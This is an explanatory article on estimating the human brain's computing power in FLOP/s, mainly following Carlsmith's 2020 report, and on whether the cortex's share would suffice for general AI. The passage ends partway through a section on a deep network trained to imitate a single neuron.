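# The computing power of the human brain, and whether the cortex's share would be enough for general AI

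## What is being estimated, and which parts of the brain are in question

To estimate the human brain's computing power is to estimate how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to do what a brain does. The mathematician John von Neumann gave a related figure in a book published in 1958, after his death, and many estimates have followed. Much of the interest comes from people who want to forecast artificial intelligence (AI). Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, for instance, based forecasts on when computers would catch up with the brain. Some writers argue that a computer needs to match only the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, because much of the activity in the rest of the brain runs the body. If they are right, general AI, meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, needs less hardware than a whole-brain estimate suggests.

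Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) is a more careful study of the whole-brain question than most earlier estimates. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, after consulting more than 30 experts. He warns that the people who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low figures, and that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question.

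### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The brain contains roughly 86 billion neurons, which are cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals, and about as many cells of other kinds. A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive most of its inputs, and one long fibre called the axon that carries its output away and splits at the far end to reach other cells. A synapse is the junction where an axon's ending meets another neuron, usually on a dendrite.

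Neurons signal mainly by spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. A neuron at rest has a voltage of about −70 millivolts across its outer membrane, and incoming signals raise or lower that voltage. If it rises to a threshold of around −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, charged particles flow in, and a spike travels down the axon. When the spike reaches a synapse, it can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters, which cross a tiny gap and open channels in the receiving neuron, changing its voltage. Carlsmith calls the arrival of one spike at one synapse a "spike through synapse", and most estimates of the brain's computing power start by counting these events.

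Synapses differ in how strongly they affect the receiving neuron, and some make it less likely to fire. Modellers often summarise a synapse's expected effect in a single number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with experience, which is one of the main ways a brain learns.

The firing decision is the process by which a neuron's inputs determine whether and when it spikes. In the simplest model it is a sum. Let xᵢ be 1 if a spike has just arrived at synapse i and 0 if none has, let wᵢ be the weight of that synapse, and let θ be the threshold. The neuron fires if

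w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ θ.

The idea behind this model goes back to 1943, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts treated each neuron as a logic device that either turns on or does not, and argued that a network of such devices could carry out simple calculations, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025). If neurons work this way, the brain's activity is easy to convert into arithmetic, because each spike through a synapse counts as about one addition.

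Real neurons are more complicated than the sum assumes. Dendrites may transform signals on their way to the cell body, other cells and diffusing chemicals also carry signals, and the sum leaves out much of the molecular machinery inside a neuron. The main uncertainty in the subject is how much of this a computer would have to reproduce. Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a shorter summary of the study, gives the usual reason for leaving most of it out, which is that a process inside a cell can matter to what the brain does only if it affects the signals that cell sends to others. A model that reproduces those signals may therefore omit the rest. This principle is sound, but it does not settle how complicated a model has to be to reproduce the signals.

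### The cortex, the cerebellum and the structures beneath

The cerebral cortex is a sheet of tissue two to four millimetres thick that covers the brain's two hemispheres. Some of its areas handle sight, hearing, touch and the control of voluntary movement. The association areas between them contribute to perception, thought and decision-making. About nine-tenths of the human cortex is neocortex, which only mammals have and which has six layers of neurons. The rest, the allocortex, has three or four layers.

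The cerebellum sits at the back of the head, below the cerebral hemispheres. It holds most of the brain's neurons and is best known for coordinating movement. Its tightly folded surface is made up of hundreds or thousands of modules, each with the same few cell types arranged in nearly the same way.

The subcortical structures lie under the cortex. The thalamus relays signals from most of the senses to the cortex. The basal ganglia help regulate movement and behaviour. The hypothalamus helps control temperature, hunger and hormones. The brainstem, which joins the brain to the spinal cord, helps keep breathing and circulation going.

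The hippocampus, which people need to form new memories of events, is allocortex by its layers, but many descriptions list it among the structures beneath the cortex, so anyone who says that only the cortex matters has to decide whether to include it. Researchers who count neurons divide the brain differently. *All brains are made of this*, which compares cell counts across 27 mammal species, uses three regions: the cerebral cortex together with the white matter (the cabling) under it, the cerebellum, and a "rest of brain" that combines the brainstem, the striatum (the largest part of the basal ganglia) and the diencephalon, which includes the thalamus and hypothalamus.

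### What FLOP/s measures

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. An amount of arithmetic is measured in FLOP, and speed is measured in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. A job of 10¹⁵ FLOP takes one second on a machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and more than eleven days on one that runs at 10⁹ FLOP/s. Speed matters here because people have limited time to think.

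An estimate in FLOP/s rests only on the assumption that enough arithmetic could reproduce what the brain achieves, whether or not the brain does floating-point arithmetic or resembles a computer in any other way.

The measure leaves out memory capacity and how quickly a computer can move information to where it is needed. If either is inadequate, the computer's arithmetic units sit idle. Carlsmith gives the example of Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation without the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store its synaptic weights, so he had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

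A further difficulty is that a chip's advertised speed usually holds for dense matrix multiplication, in which every number in one block combines with every number in another, whereas a neuron connects to only a small fraction of its neighbours. A commenter on the LessWrong post *thoughts on hardware compute requirements for agi* estimates what this means for a single graphics card, the 4090, which reaches 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on dense work. The commenter starts with 10¹⁴ synapses, multiplies by ten because a dense calculation must also process the connections that do not exist, and updates everything 100 times a second, which requires 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The commenter adds that the card's memory would be too slow to supply data for even dense arithmetic at full speed. The inputs are rough, and a cleverer program might skip many of the missing connections, but the chip's usable speed does fall short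 of its advertised speed.

Carlsmith makes the simplifying assumption that memory, bandwidth and other resources are available in adequate though not absurd amounts, and estimates only the arithmetic required. For the brain model to which he assigns detailed probabilities, he also assumes that the machine can use its FLOP/s on sparse connections without waste. His figures alone therefore cannot show that any particular computer could do a brain's work.

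### "Enough", "the minimum" and "equivalent"

Given those idealisations, Carlsmith asks how strongly the brain supports the claim that some number of FLOP/s, F, is enough to perform any task the human brain can perform. He defines a task as a specified relation between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a complex software problem and producing working code within an hour, or taking no more than a week to review a paper submitted to the journal *Nature*. The definition covers everything the brain contributes to such results, and a machine may use any method to obtain them. It excludes consciousness and moral status, in so far as these are something beyond inputs and outputs. If a task also needs a body, only the brain's role counts. The question assumes that the machine has the right software, which may be very hard to create.

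He explains the word "enough" with an analogy. Suppose you want to build a brick bridge across the local river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. You have only one existing bridge to study. If it is made of bricks, you can count them, and if it is made of steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would do the same job. You might end up confident that 100,000 bricks are enough. You would still not know the minimum, because you have studied one bridge without working out how few bricks a bridge like it could need.

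If the estimate is right, a machine with F FLOP/s has enough arithmetic, but a machine with a thousandth of F may also have enough, so falling short of the estimate doesn't prove that a machine is incapable. For some tasks, the minimum could be close to F. Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, expected that the brain performs at least a few tasks in close to the most efficient way possible while using most of its resources, but Carlsmith did not investigate the claim.

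"Equivalent" is a worse word. If the old bridge is steel, nobody can say what number of bricks is equivalent to it without first saying what the comparison is for. Carlsmith finds four things that people might have in mind when they speak of the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain:

- **Task-performance alone.** This is the smallest number of FLOP/s that could match the brain's results by any method. The idea is simple, but one existing brain is poor evidence about the theoretical limits of efficiency.
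- **Task-performance in a brain-like way.** The answer now depends on how close the likeness must be, and no degree of likeness stands out as the right one.
- **Task-performance by a system that somebody could find.** Human engineers might build it, or a training procedure or a process like evolution might produce it. This matters most to forecasters, and it raises hard questions about which systems each kind of search could reach.
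- **A rating like a computer's.** Here the question is how many operations per second the brain itself carries out.

The trouble with brain-likeness arises even for machines that engineers fully understand. Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s it would take to play the video game Donkey Kong the way an old microprocessor, the MOS 6502, does. The answer depends on whether a copy must reproduce each transistor or only the logic gates, and on whether it may use a different circuit for addition. A transistor-by-transistor simulation of a modern graphics chip would need many more FLOP/s than the chip itself delivers, so the same procedure applied to a brain could greatly overstate its capacity.

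Rating the brain the way we rate computers has a similar problem, because "operation" has no fixed meaning. The brain opens and closes ion channels far more often than it passes spikes through synapses, and anyone who counts the spikes has to explain why they are the operations that matter. For such reasons, Carlsmith drops equivalence from his main question and looks only for amounts of computing power that would be enough.

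### The argument for a cortex-sized budget

Carlsmith's question concerns the whole brain. The claim that the cortex's share would be enough for general AI needs more, and it has four premises:

1. Some number of FLOP/s, F, is enough for the whole brain's task-performance.
2. General intelligence needs only what the cortex contributes to that performance.
3. The cortex's contribution costs C FLOP/s, which is less than F. (C is the cortical-level compute.)
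4. Engineers can build machines that deliver C FLOP/s, and can supply the computation needed to train a system of that size.

If all four hold, a shortage of arithmetic does not stand in the way of general AI.

The claim that F is enough assumes that ordinary, non-quantum computers can perform the brain's tasks. Carlsmith describes this assumption as widely shared, though some people dispute it. *Minding the gap between artificial and human computers*, a hypothesis article from the University of Illinois, argues that devices would need new computing paradigms to replicate humans. Replicating a human is harder than matching a human's outputs, however, so the objection bears on F only if whatever ordinary computers lack affects performance. A more ordinary concern is that modeling neurons takes far more computation than the usual estimates allow. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that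 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, but a finding that good performance depends on fine molecular detail would raise F by many orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Neuroscientists would struggle to rule this out. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real animal across a wide range of conditions. A modern computer can easily run simple neuron models of a network that small, so the failure seems to come more from a lack of knowledge than a lack of computing power. But it also means that no one has tested the simple models against the complete behaviour of even a small animal.

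The premise about the cortex would fail if damage elsewhere in the brain regularly destroyed reasoning or learning in people whose cortex was intact. Such cases need careful reading, because a brainstem injury can leave a person in a coma, but so can a loss of blood supply, which is not part of the brain's computation. The strongest evidence against the premise would be that the cerebellum or a subcortical structure does some of the thinking, or that the cortex cannot learn without signals that only those structures compute. Even then, if F is enough for everything a brain does, it is enough for general intelligence, so the computing power required would only rise from C to F.

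How far C falls below F depends on what one counts. The cortex has about 16 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons by the standard figure, though Pittella (2024), in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, also lists a 2023 count that averaged only 10.2 billion. If computation scales with the number of neurons, C is much smaller than F. *The scale of the brain vs machine learning* (2022), a blog post that compares brains with AI models, points out that most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, but that its effective parameters, the adjustable numbers in which a network stores what it has learned, come mainly from synapses. If computation scales with synapses instead, or if a cortical neuron computes much more than a cerebellar one, C could be most of F. Even if C were half of F, the difference would be small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates, which is several orders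 of magnitude.

The premise about machines could be false even if they have ample FLOP/s, because they might have too little memory or bandwidth. It could also be false because training a system can take far more computation than running it. The image-recognition network ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many. Hardware that can run a system may therefore be available long before anyone can afford to train it.

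Someone with enough computation for training would still have to find a method and data that produce general intelligence. Carlsmith stresses that this could be extremely difficult, perhaps prohibitively so, even on computers that could run the finished system.

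## Counting the signals that cross synapses

Most estimates of the brain's computing power come from multiplying three numbers. Let S be the number of synapses, r the average number of spikes that reach each synapse per second, and c the number of FLOP a computer needs to reproduce what one arriving spike does. Then

FLOP/s = S × r × c.

The product S × r is the number of spikes through synapses per second, and c turns that count into arithmetic. Carlsmith uses 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, 0.1 to 1 spike per second, and 1 to 100 FLOP per arriving spike. The three low values give

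10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s,

and the three high values give

10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The result spans four orders of magnitude. One comes from the synapse count, one from the firing rate and two from the number of FLOP per arriving spike, so even exact counts of synapses and spikes would leave an uncertainty of a factor of 100. The middle of each range on a logarithmic scale (about 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per arriving spike) gives about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same figure that Carlsmith thought more likely than not to be enough.

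Strictly, r should be an average over synapses, because a neuron whose axon makes 10,000 synapses produces ten times as many arrivals per spike as one whose axon makes 1,000. But researchers report firing rates averaged over neurons. If the neurons that fire most often also make the most synapses, the formula underestimates the total.

### How many synapses there are

Carlsmith rounds the number of neurons up to 100 billion and assumes each has 1,000 to 10,000 synapses, a range he takes from a standard neuroscience textbook. Synapses are much harder to count than neurons because they begin to decay soon after death and are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, so researchers need an electron microscope to see them.

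Measurements of the cortex offer a check on the range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. *The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) used a density of 700 million synapses per cubic millimetre, which is close to other published densities, and a human neocortex volume of 475,000 cubic millimetres. These figures imply about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the neocortex alone. The volume is less certain than the density, since an earlier study of a single brain found about twice as much cortex. Even twice as many synapses would fit within the range, although the cerebellum and the subcortical structures would add more.

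### How often neurons fire

In slices of human cortex, researchers have driven one type of neuron to an average of 338 spikes per second, but neurons in living animals usually fire only 0.01 to 10 times per second. The experts Carlsmith consulted tended to assume averages of 1 to 10 spikes per second. He chose a lower range, mainly because of Lennie's calculation of how many spikes the cortex has the energy to produce.

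The calculation works like a household budget, in units of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy:

1. Brain scans show that each gram of human cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose a minute. A molecule of glucose yields about 30 molecules of ATP, so the 475 grams of cortex have about 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules to spend per minute.
2. Pumps in the cell membrane push sodium out and potassium in, which restores the balance that spikes disturb. A drug that blocks these pumps cuts energy use by about half, so the pumps consume about 1.7 × 10²¹ molecules.
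3. Neurons and their supporting cells need the pumps even when they are silent, to maintain their resting voltage. That takes 1.3 × 10²¹ molecules and leaves about 3.9 × 10²⁰ for spikes.
4. Each spike costs about 2.2 × 10⁹ molecules in pumping. Lennie obtained this figure by scaling up a model of a rat neuron to allow for the longer branches and more numerous synapses of human ones.
5. The cortex has about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons on his count. Dividing the budget for spikes by 60 seconds, by the cost of a spike and by the number of neurons gives 0.16 spikes per second.

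AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (2015), a page by an AI forecasting research group, repeats the calculation and gets the same answer. It treats the 2.2 × 10⁹ in the fourth step as a small slip, because Lennie elsewhere gives 2.4 × 10⁹ as the energy used by a spike. But the larger figure includes the release and recycling of neurotransmitter, so the smaller one is right for a budget that covers only the pumps.

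The weak point is the third step, which subtracts one large number from another that is not much larger. If the pumps used 40 per cent of the cortex's energy instead of 50, the sustainable rate would fall to 0.02 spikes per second, and if they used 60 per cent it would rise to 0.30. Both shares appear in the literature. In judging how much computing power would be enough, the only dangerous error is an estimate that is too low, and there are limits to how far the true rate could exceed it. Lennie changed five inputs at once, each in the direction that allows more spikes, and reached 0.94 per second. AI Impacts had little confidence in the scaling from rats to humans and noted that other researchers attribute a larger share of the energy to spiking. Even so, if signalling used all the energy, the rate would be only about eight times higher, and the group thought it unlikely that the true rate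 exceeds the estimate by much more than a factor of ten.

The brain's energy supply limits how fast cortical neurons can fire on average. Lennie estimated that a cortex whose neurons averaged 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 per second it would use more than the whole body. Individual neurons can still fire fast for short periods if most others stay quiet. If an active neuron fires 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds, the energy budget can support one such neuron in every 312.

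Researchers record much higher rates than Lennie's average. In *The cortical energy needed for conscious perception*, which uses firing rates to estimate energy consumption, pyramidal cells (the main excitatory neurons of the cortex) in the primary auditory area have a baseline rate of about 25 spikes per second, more than 150 times Lennie's figure. Much of the gap could come from which cells are recorded. Researchers using electrodes find neurons by their spikes, so they easily miss silent ones, and according to the same study, its recordings probably come mostly from large, fast-firing cells. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Shoham and colleagues (2005) that more than 90 per cent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may fire too rarely for ordinary recordings to detect.

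The energy argument is persuasive for the cortex, but Carlsmith applies its result to the whole brain. That step is less certain because most neurons are in the cerebellum, and some cerebellar cells are always active. If neurons across the whole brain averaged 10 spikes per second, the top of his range would rise from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

### What one arriving spike costs

The lowest estimate is one FLOP per spike, for adding the synaptic weight to the neuron's total as in the simple model. The program can skip the step some writers include of first multiplying the weight by the signal, because a spike either arrives or does not, so the multiplier is always 1 or 0. Artificial neural networks need both operations because their units pass on graded numbers. Researchers often compare these numbers to firing rates, and since it takes several spikes to convey a rate, two FLOP per number is fewer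 than two per spike.

Real synapses act more slowly than a single addition suggests. The channels that an arriving spike opens take some milliseconds to close, so the effect on the voltage rises and fades. Two spikes therefore reinforce each other if they arrive close together, but may not if they are further apart.

The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar (2010) treated this time course as central to what a synapse computes. He described the synapse as a filter that turns a brief pulse into a smooth response lasting 20 milliseconds, and estimated that this takes at least 40 FLOP. He may have been counting two operations per millisecond, although Carlsmith was not sure exactly what he had in mind. Sarpeshkar's total for the brain, which also covers learning and firing decisions, was at least 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. With his 2.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses and 5 spikes per second, that is about 50 FLOP for each spike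 arriving at a synapse.

A program may be able to avoid most of this computation. If many synapses on a neuron have the same time course and their effects add together, the program can add every arrival to one shared total and let the total fade. It computes the fading once per time step for the whole group, and each arrival again takes a single addition. Two of the experts Carlsmith spoke to thought that models could summarise the time course fairly easily or leave it out. The shortcut fails where neighbouring synapses change one another's effects, so the case for one FLOP per arrival partly depends on how simple dendrites are.

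Synapses are also unreliable. The probability that a spike reaching a release site triggers the release of neurotransmitter varies from below 0.1 at some sites to above 0.9 at others. Paul Christiano thought that a computer could imitate this with little computation by drawing from a simple probability distribution. Erik De Schutter, a neuroscientist, considered it an open question whether the brain manipulates the randomness in more complicated ways.

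Carlsmith chose 100 FLOP as his upper figure to cover Sarpeshkar's 40 and leave some room for complications like these. The figure is a judgement and deserves less trust than the other inputs. It would not cover a detailed model of the molecular machinery at synapses, much of which remains poorly understood.

### How many bits a synapse holds

The precision of the arithmetic also matters, because a chip can usually do more operations per second on shorter numbers. A standard floating-point number takes up 32 bits and a half-precision number takes up 16, but the brain seems to need even fewer bits.

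Bartol and colleagues (2015) estimated that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, or about 26 distinguishable strengths (2⁴·⁷ ≈ 26). Carlsmith also cites an argument that some synapses have as few as two strengths, or one bit, and a review that lists values from 0.25 to 5 bits. Christof Koch (1999) suggested 6 to 7 bits for a neuron's voltage, because electrical noise blurs anything finer than about a hundred levels. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit operations would be adequate. Even if synapses store a few bits more than Bartol's minimum, 16-bit arithmetic would leave ample room, so precision is a small concern compared with the number of operations.

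The number of bits per synapse matters more for memory. At 4.7 bits each, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would need about 60 to 600 terabytes for their weights alone. A simulation must also store which neurons each synapse connects, and labeling one neuron out of 86 billion takes 37 bits. Unless the program can regenerate the wiring from a rule, the labels take up far more space than the weights.

### Why earlier estimates differ

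Researchers have used versions of the formula for decades. The table shows five of them, with the inputs Carlsmith quotes from the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (1996), the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), Ray Kurzweil (1999) and the physicist Max Tegmark (2017).

| Estimate | Synapses | Spikes per second | Spikes through synapses per second | Published total per second |
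|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ synapse operations |
| Freitas | 10¹³ | 10 | 10¹⁴ | about 10¹² FLOP |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 100 | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ operations |
| Kurzweil | 10¹⁴ | 200 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations |
| Tegmark | 10¹⁵ | 1 | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁵ FLOP |

The firing rates differ by a factor of 200 and the synapse counts by a factor of 100. There is much less disagreement about how many operations to count for each arriving spike. Merkle, Kurzweil and Tegmark each count one. Bostrom counts 5 bits per signal and treats the result as operations. Freitas counts one bit and divides by 64, because the supercomputers of his day worked on 64-bit numbers. This division is why his total is so low.

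The cortex uses too little energy for the highest of these rates to be averages. Lennie calculated that an average of 100 spikes per second, Bostrom's figure, would raise the cortex's energy use 79-fold. If Kurzweil had used 0.16 spikes per second instead of 200, his total would have been about 1.6 × 10¹³, near the bottom of Carlsmith's range.

The five calculations are too similar to count as five separate pieces of evidence. As Carlsmith points out, if the basic approach is wrong, none of them is a good guide. Merkle also estimated the number of arrivals from the energy that a spike dissipates as it travels along an axon and the number of synapses it passes on the way. He got about 2 × 10¹⁵ per second, a fifth of his first figure and only twice the top of Carlsmith's range. This is a useful check on the number of signals, but not on how much computation each one requires. Kurzweil later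 allowed 1,000 calculations per arrival to cover interactions in dendrites, and his upper estimate rose to 10¹⁹ calculations per second.

### An estimate from the maximum firing rate

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, give much higher numbers, although one of their two methods is close to the same formula. They multiply the number of neurons by the FLOP that each spike represents and by the firing rate. A neuron that adds up n inputs performs n − 1 additions, so they assign 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP to each spike, about one per synapse. For the rate they use the fastest that a neuron could possibly fire. After a spike, a neuron cannot fire again for 0.5 to 1 millisecond, which sets a ceiling of 1,000 to 2,000 spikes per second. The calculation is then

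86 × 10⁹ × 10³ × 1,000 = 8.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s

at the low end and

86 × 10⁹ × 10⁴ × 2,000 = 1.72 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

at the high end, or 86 petaFLOP/s to 1.72 exaFLOP/s. With 0.1 to 1 spike per second, the same method gives about 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the same as Carlsmith's range for one FLOP per arrival. The entire difference comes from the firing rate.

The brain has nowhere near enough energy for all its neurons to fire at their maximum rate, so using that rate is not like rating a chip by its peak speed, as manufacturers do. A chip can run nearly all its arithmetic units at once. Ma and Guo cite Lennie for the energy that the brain spends on computing and communication, but his analysis rules out an average firing rate even a hundredth as high as theirs.

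Their headline figure of 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s comes from their other method. They estimate how much information the brain could store, then convert that to FLOP/s by assuming that the brain processes the whole store every 50 milliseconds and that each operation involves three 64-bit numbers. The storage estimate assumes that neurons can distinguish moments as little as 5.4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds apart, which is the Planck time. Nothing suggests that neurons, whose spikes last about a millisecond, have anything like that precision, so the headline figure is not good evidence that the synaptic count is too low.

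### What idle synapses cost

All these estimates count operations at a synapse only when a spike arrives. Carlsmith calls this the "sparse FLOPs assumption". It is reasonable if a synapse's weight stays the same between spikes, because a synapse that receives no spike adds zero to the neuron's total, and a program can skip that addition without changing the result.

Many brain simulations instead divide time into short steps and update every synapse at every step, whether or not a signal has arrived. With steps of one millisecond, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses require 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second. The event-based count is only 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, so updating at every step can multiply the number of updates by 1,000 to 10,000, even if the model of each synapse is no more realistic. If each update took 10 FLOP, the total would be 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and steps of a tenth of a millisecond would make it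 ten times higher.

A program can also simulate a synapse with a realistic time course by updating it only from when a spike arrives until the response has faded. At one spike per second, a response of 20 milliseconds keeps the synapse active for 2 per cent of the time. With 10¹⁵ synapses, the program makes 2 × 10¹⁶ updates per second, instead of the 10¹⁸ needed to update every synapse each millisecond. In a large simulation of the cortex, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues (2009) updated neurons at every step but synapses only when spikes arrived.

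The event-based count is better for estimating how much arithmetic the brain's performance requires, because the extra updates reflect how people write simulations more than anything the brain does. The saving is harder to achieve on real machines. In 2013, researchers used the K computer, a Japanese supercomputer that could perform about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, to simulate 1.73 billion neurons joined by 10.4 trillion synapses. The neurons fired an average of 4.4 times per second, so one second of activity involved about 4.6 × 10¹³ spike arrivals at synapses. Based on the event-based count, the machine should have finished in a small fraction of a second, but the simulation took 40 minutes.

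The assumption covers only synapses. A neuron's voltage keeps changing between spikes, so a program may have to update every neuron at every step even if it ignores idle synapses. For 10¹¹ neurons and one-millisecond steps, that means 10¹⁴ updates per second, which is about the number of spikes arriving at synapses each second in the middle of Carlsmith's range. If each neuron's update takes much more than a few FLOP, the neurons could need more computation than the synapses.

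## How much computation a single neuron performs

The neuroscientist Barak Pearlmutter told Carlsmith that the computation needed for firing decisions would be "in the noise" compared with that needed for synapses, because the brain has far fewer neurons than synapses. That is true only if updating each neuron takes little computation, since a program may have to update all of them at every time step. The computation needed for firing decisions therefore depends on how detailed a model of the neuron has to be.

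### What different neuron models cost

Models of when a neuron fires range from a single arithmetic operation to reconstructions of the cell's whole branching structure. The table gives Carlsmith's figures for four of them, scaled to 10¹¹ neurons.

| Model | FLOP per update | Updates per second | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold unit | 1 | 100 | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 1,000 | about 10¹⁵ |
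| Hodgkin-Huxley model | 120 | 10,000 | about 10¹⁷ |
| Deep network of Beniaguev and colleagues | about 10⁷ | 1,000 | about 10²¹ |

The threshold unit, a kind common in artificial neural networks, outputs the sum of its inputs if the sum is positive and zero otherwise. This takes only one operation because the operations counted for synapses already include the sum.

Eugene Izhikevich's model has two equations. Let v be the neuron's voltage in millivolts, u a variable that pulls the voltage back down after activity, and I the incoming current. With time in milliseconds,

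dv/dt = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

du/dt = a(bv − u).

When v reaches 30, the neuron has fired, and the program resets v to a value c and adds d to u. Different choices of a, b, c and d produce different firing patterns, such as a neuron that fires quickly at first and then slows down under a steady input. Izhikevich counted 13 FLOP for each simulated millisecond, so the whole brain would need

13 × 1,000 × 10¹¹ = 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

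The Hodgkin-Huxley model represents the channels that let sodium and potassium through the membrane. It needs smaller time steps and more arithmetic in each, so it takes about 100 times as much computation as Izhikevich's model. Izhikevich argued that the extra detail adds little, because a change of variables turns a whole class of such models into his own. The spiking models that need the least computation simply add up inputs, leak charge and fire at a threshold. He said these models cannot reproduce some basic behaviour of cortical neurons, including the way their firing slows under steady input.

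The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends heavily on how often the program updates it. Some networks of simple spiking neurons synchronise correctly only with steps of a thousandth of a millisecond, which would require 1,000 times as much computation as one-millisecond steps. But Chris Eliasmith typically uses one-millisecond steps in his simulations, which recognise digits and predict sequences. Paul Christiano suggested that a program might not need to check at every step whether a neuron fires, because it could collect the inputs over a longer period and then work out all the output spikes at once. Rahul Sarpeshkar's estimate appears to count the computation for a millisecond of the Hodgkin-Huxley model, about 1,200 FLOP, only when a neuron spikes. At one spike per second, that reduces the brain's total from 1.2 × 10¹⁷ to 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

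Carlsmith thinks matching the brain's task performance requires less than a Hodgkin-Huxley model of every neuron, so he uses 10¹⁷ FLOP/s as his high estimate for firing decisions. His low estimate is 10¹³ FLOP/s, and he treats the Izhikevich figure of 10¹⁵ as a reasonable default. His range for synapses is the same, so including firing decisions roughly doubles the total, which matters little when each part is uncertain by four orders of magnitude.

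He relies partly on how well simple models predict real spikes. In a review by Richard Naud and Wulfram Gerstner (2012), simplified models predicted 60 to 82 per cent of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons, and 60 to 100 per cent for a fast-firing type of cell. But experimenters produced those spikes by injecting current directly into the cell bodies of neurons outside the living brain, so a model can predict them without representing anything that happens in the dendrites, where most inputs arrive.

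### What the dendrites add

Dendrites can process signals as well as carry them to the cell body. Two inputs that arrive close together on one branch may have more or less effect than the sum of their separate effects, and some branches produce their own spikes. Moore and colleagues (2017) recorded dendrites in living animals and found that the dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during deep sleep and ten times as often during exploration. They suggested that dendritic spikes might account for most of the energy the brain uses. If so, the spikes probably do something useful, because the brain has little energy to waste.

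Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested that computation in the dendrites need not add much arithmetic. In many accounts, a dendritic branch sums its inputs and applies a nonlinear operation, such as a threshold, to the result. Because the branches form a tree, a neuron cannot have more of these operations than it has inputs.

Carlsmith illustrates the argument with a neuron that has 1,000 inputs. A model without dendrites adds all the inputs (1,000 FLOP) and applies one nonlinear operation (10 FLOP), for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each branch adds up 100 inputs and applies its own nonlinear operation, which takes 110 FLOP. The cell body then adds the ten results and applies a final operation, which takes another 20 FLOP and brings the total to 1,120. Each branch increases the total by only 11 FLOP, so even one branch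 for every input would add 11,000 FLOP, about 11 times the total without dendrites.

The comparison is less favourable if the simple model skips idle synapses. At one spike per second, a neuron with 1,000 inputs receives only about one spike each millisecond, so the basic sum costs about one FLOP. If the program must also update 100 branches every millisecond, they cost 1,100 FLOP, a thousand times as much. For 10¹¹ neurons, that comes to

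1,100 × 1,000 × 10¹¹ = 1.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s,

almost exactly the cost of the Hodgkin-Huxley model. Carlsmith's high estimate thus leaves room for about 100 simple subunits in every neuron.

Real neurons may have fewer subunits. Several experts told Carlsmith that a small number would probably be adequate. Panayiota Poirazi and colleagues (2003) found that a two-layer network explained 94 per cent of the variance in the output of a detailed pyramidal neuron model, compared with 82 per cent for a single layer. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a review by researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, reports that a human neuron can support about 25 independent NMDA spikes, a type of dendritic spike, and a rat neuron about 14. If 25 simple subunits were enough, simulating the dendrites of 10¹¹ neurons would take less than 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.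 Shaul Druckmann, another neuroscientist Carlsmith consulted, was not persuaded that small networks of this sort capture what dendrites do.

### A deep network that imitates one neuron

The best-known evidence for a much higher estimate comes from the same university. Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021) reports that David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained an artificial neural network to mimic a simulated neuron. The simulated neuron was a detailed model of a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rodent's cortex. They fed random spikes into synapses all over its dendrites, recorded its voltage and output spikes, and trained the network to predict both at a resolution of one millisecond. They released the work as a preprint and published it in *Neuron* in 2021.

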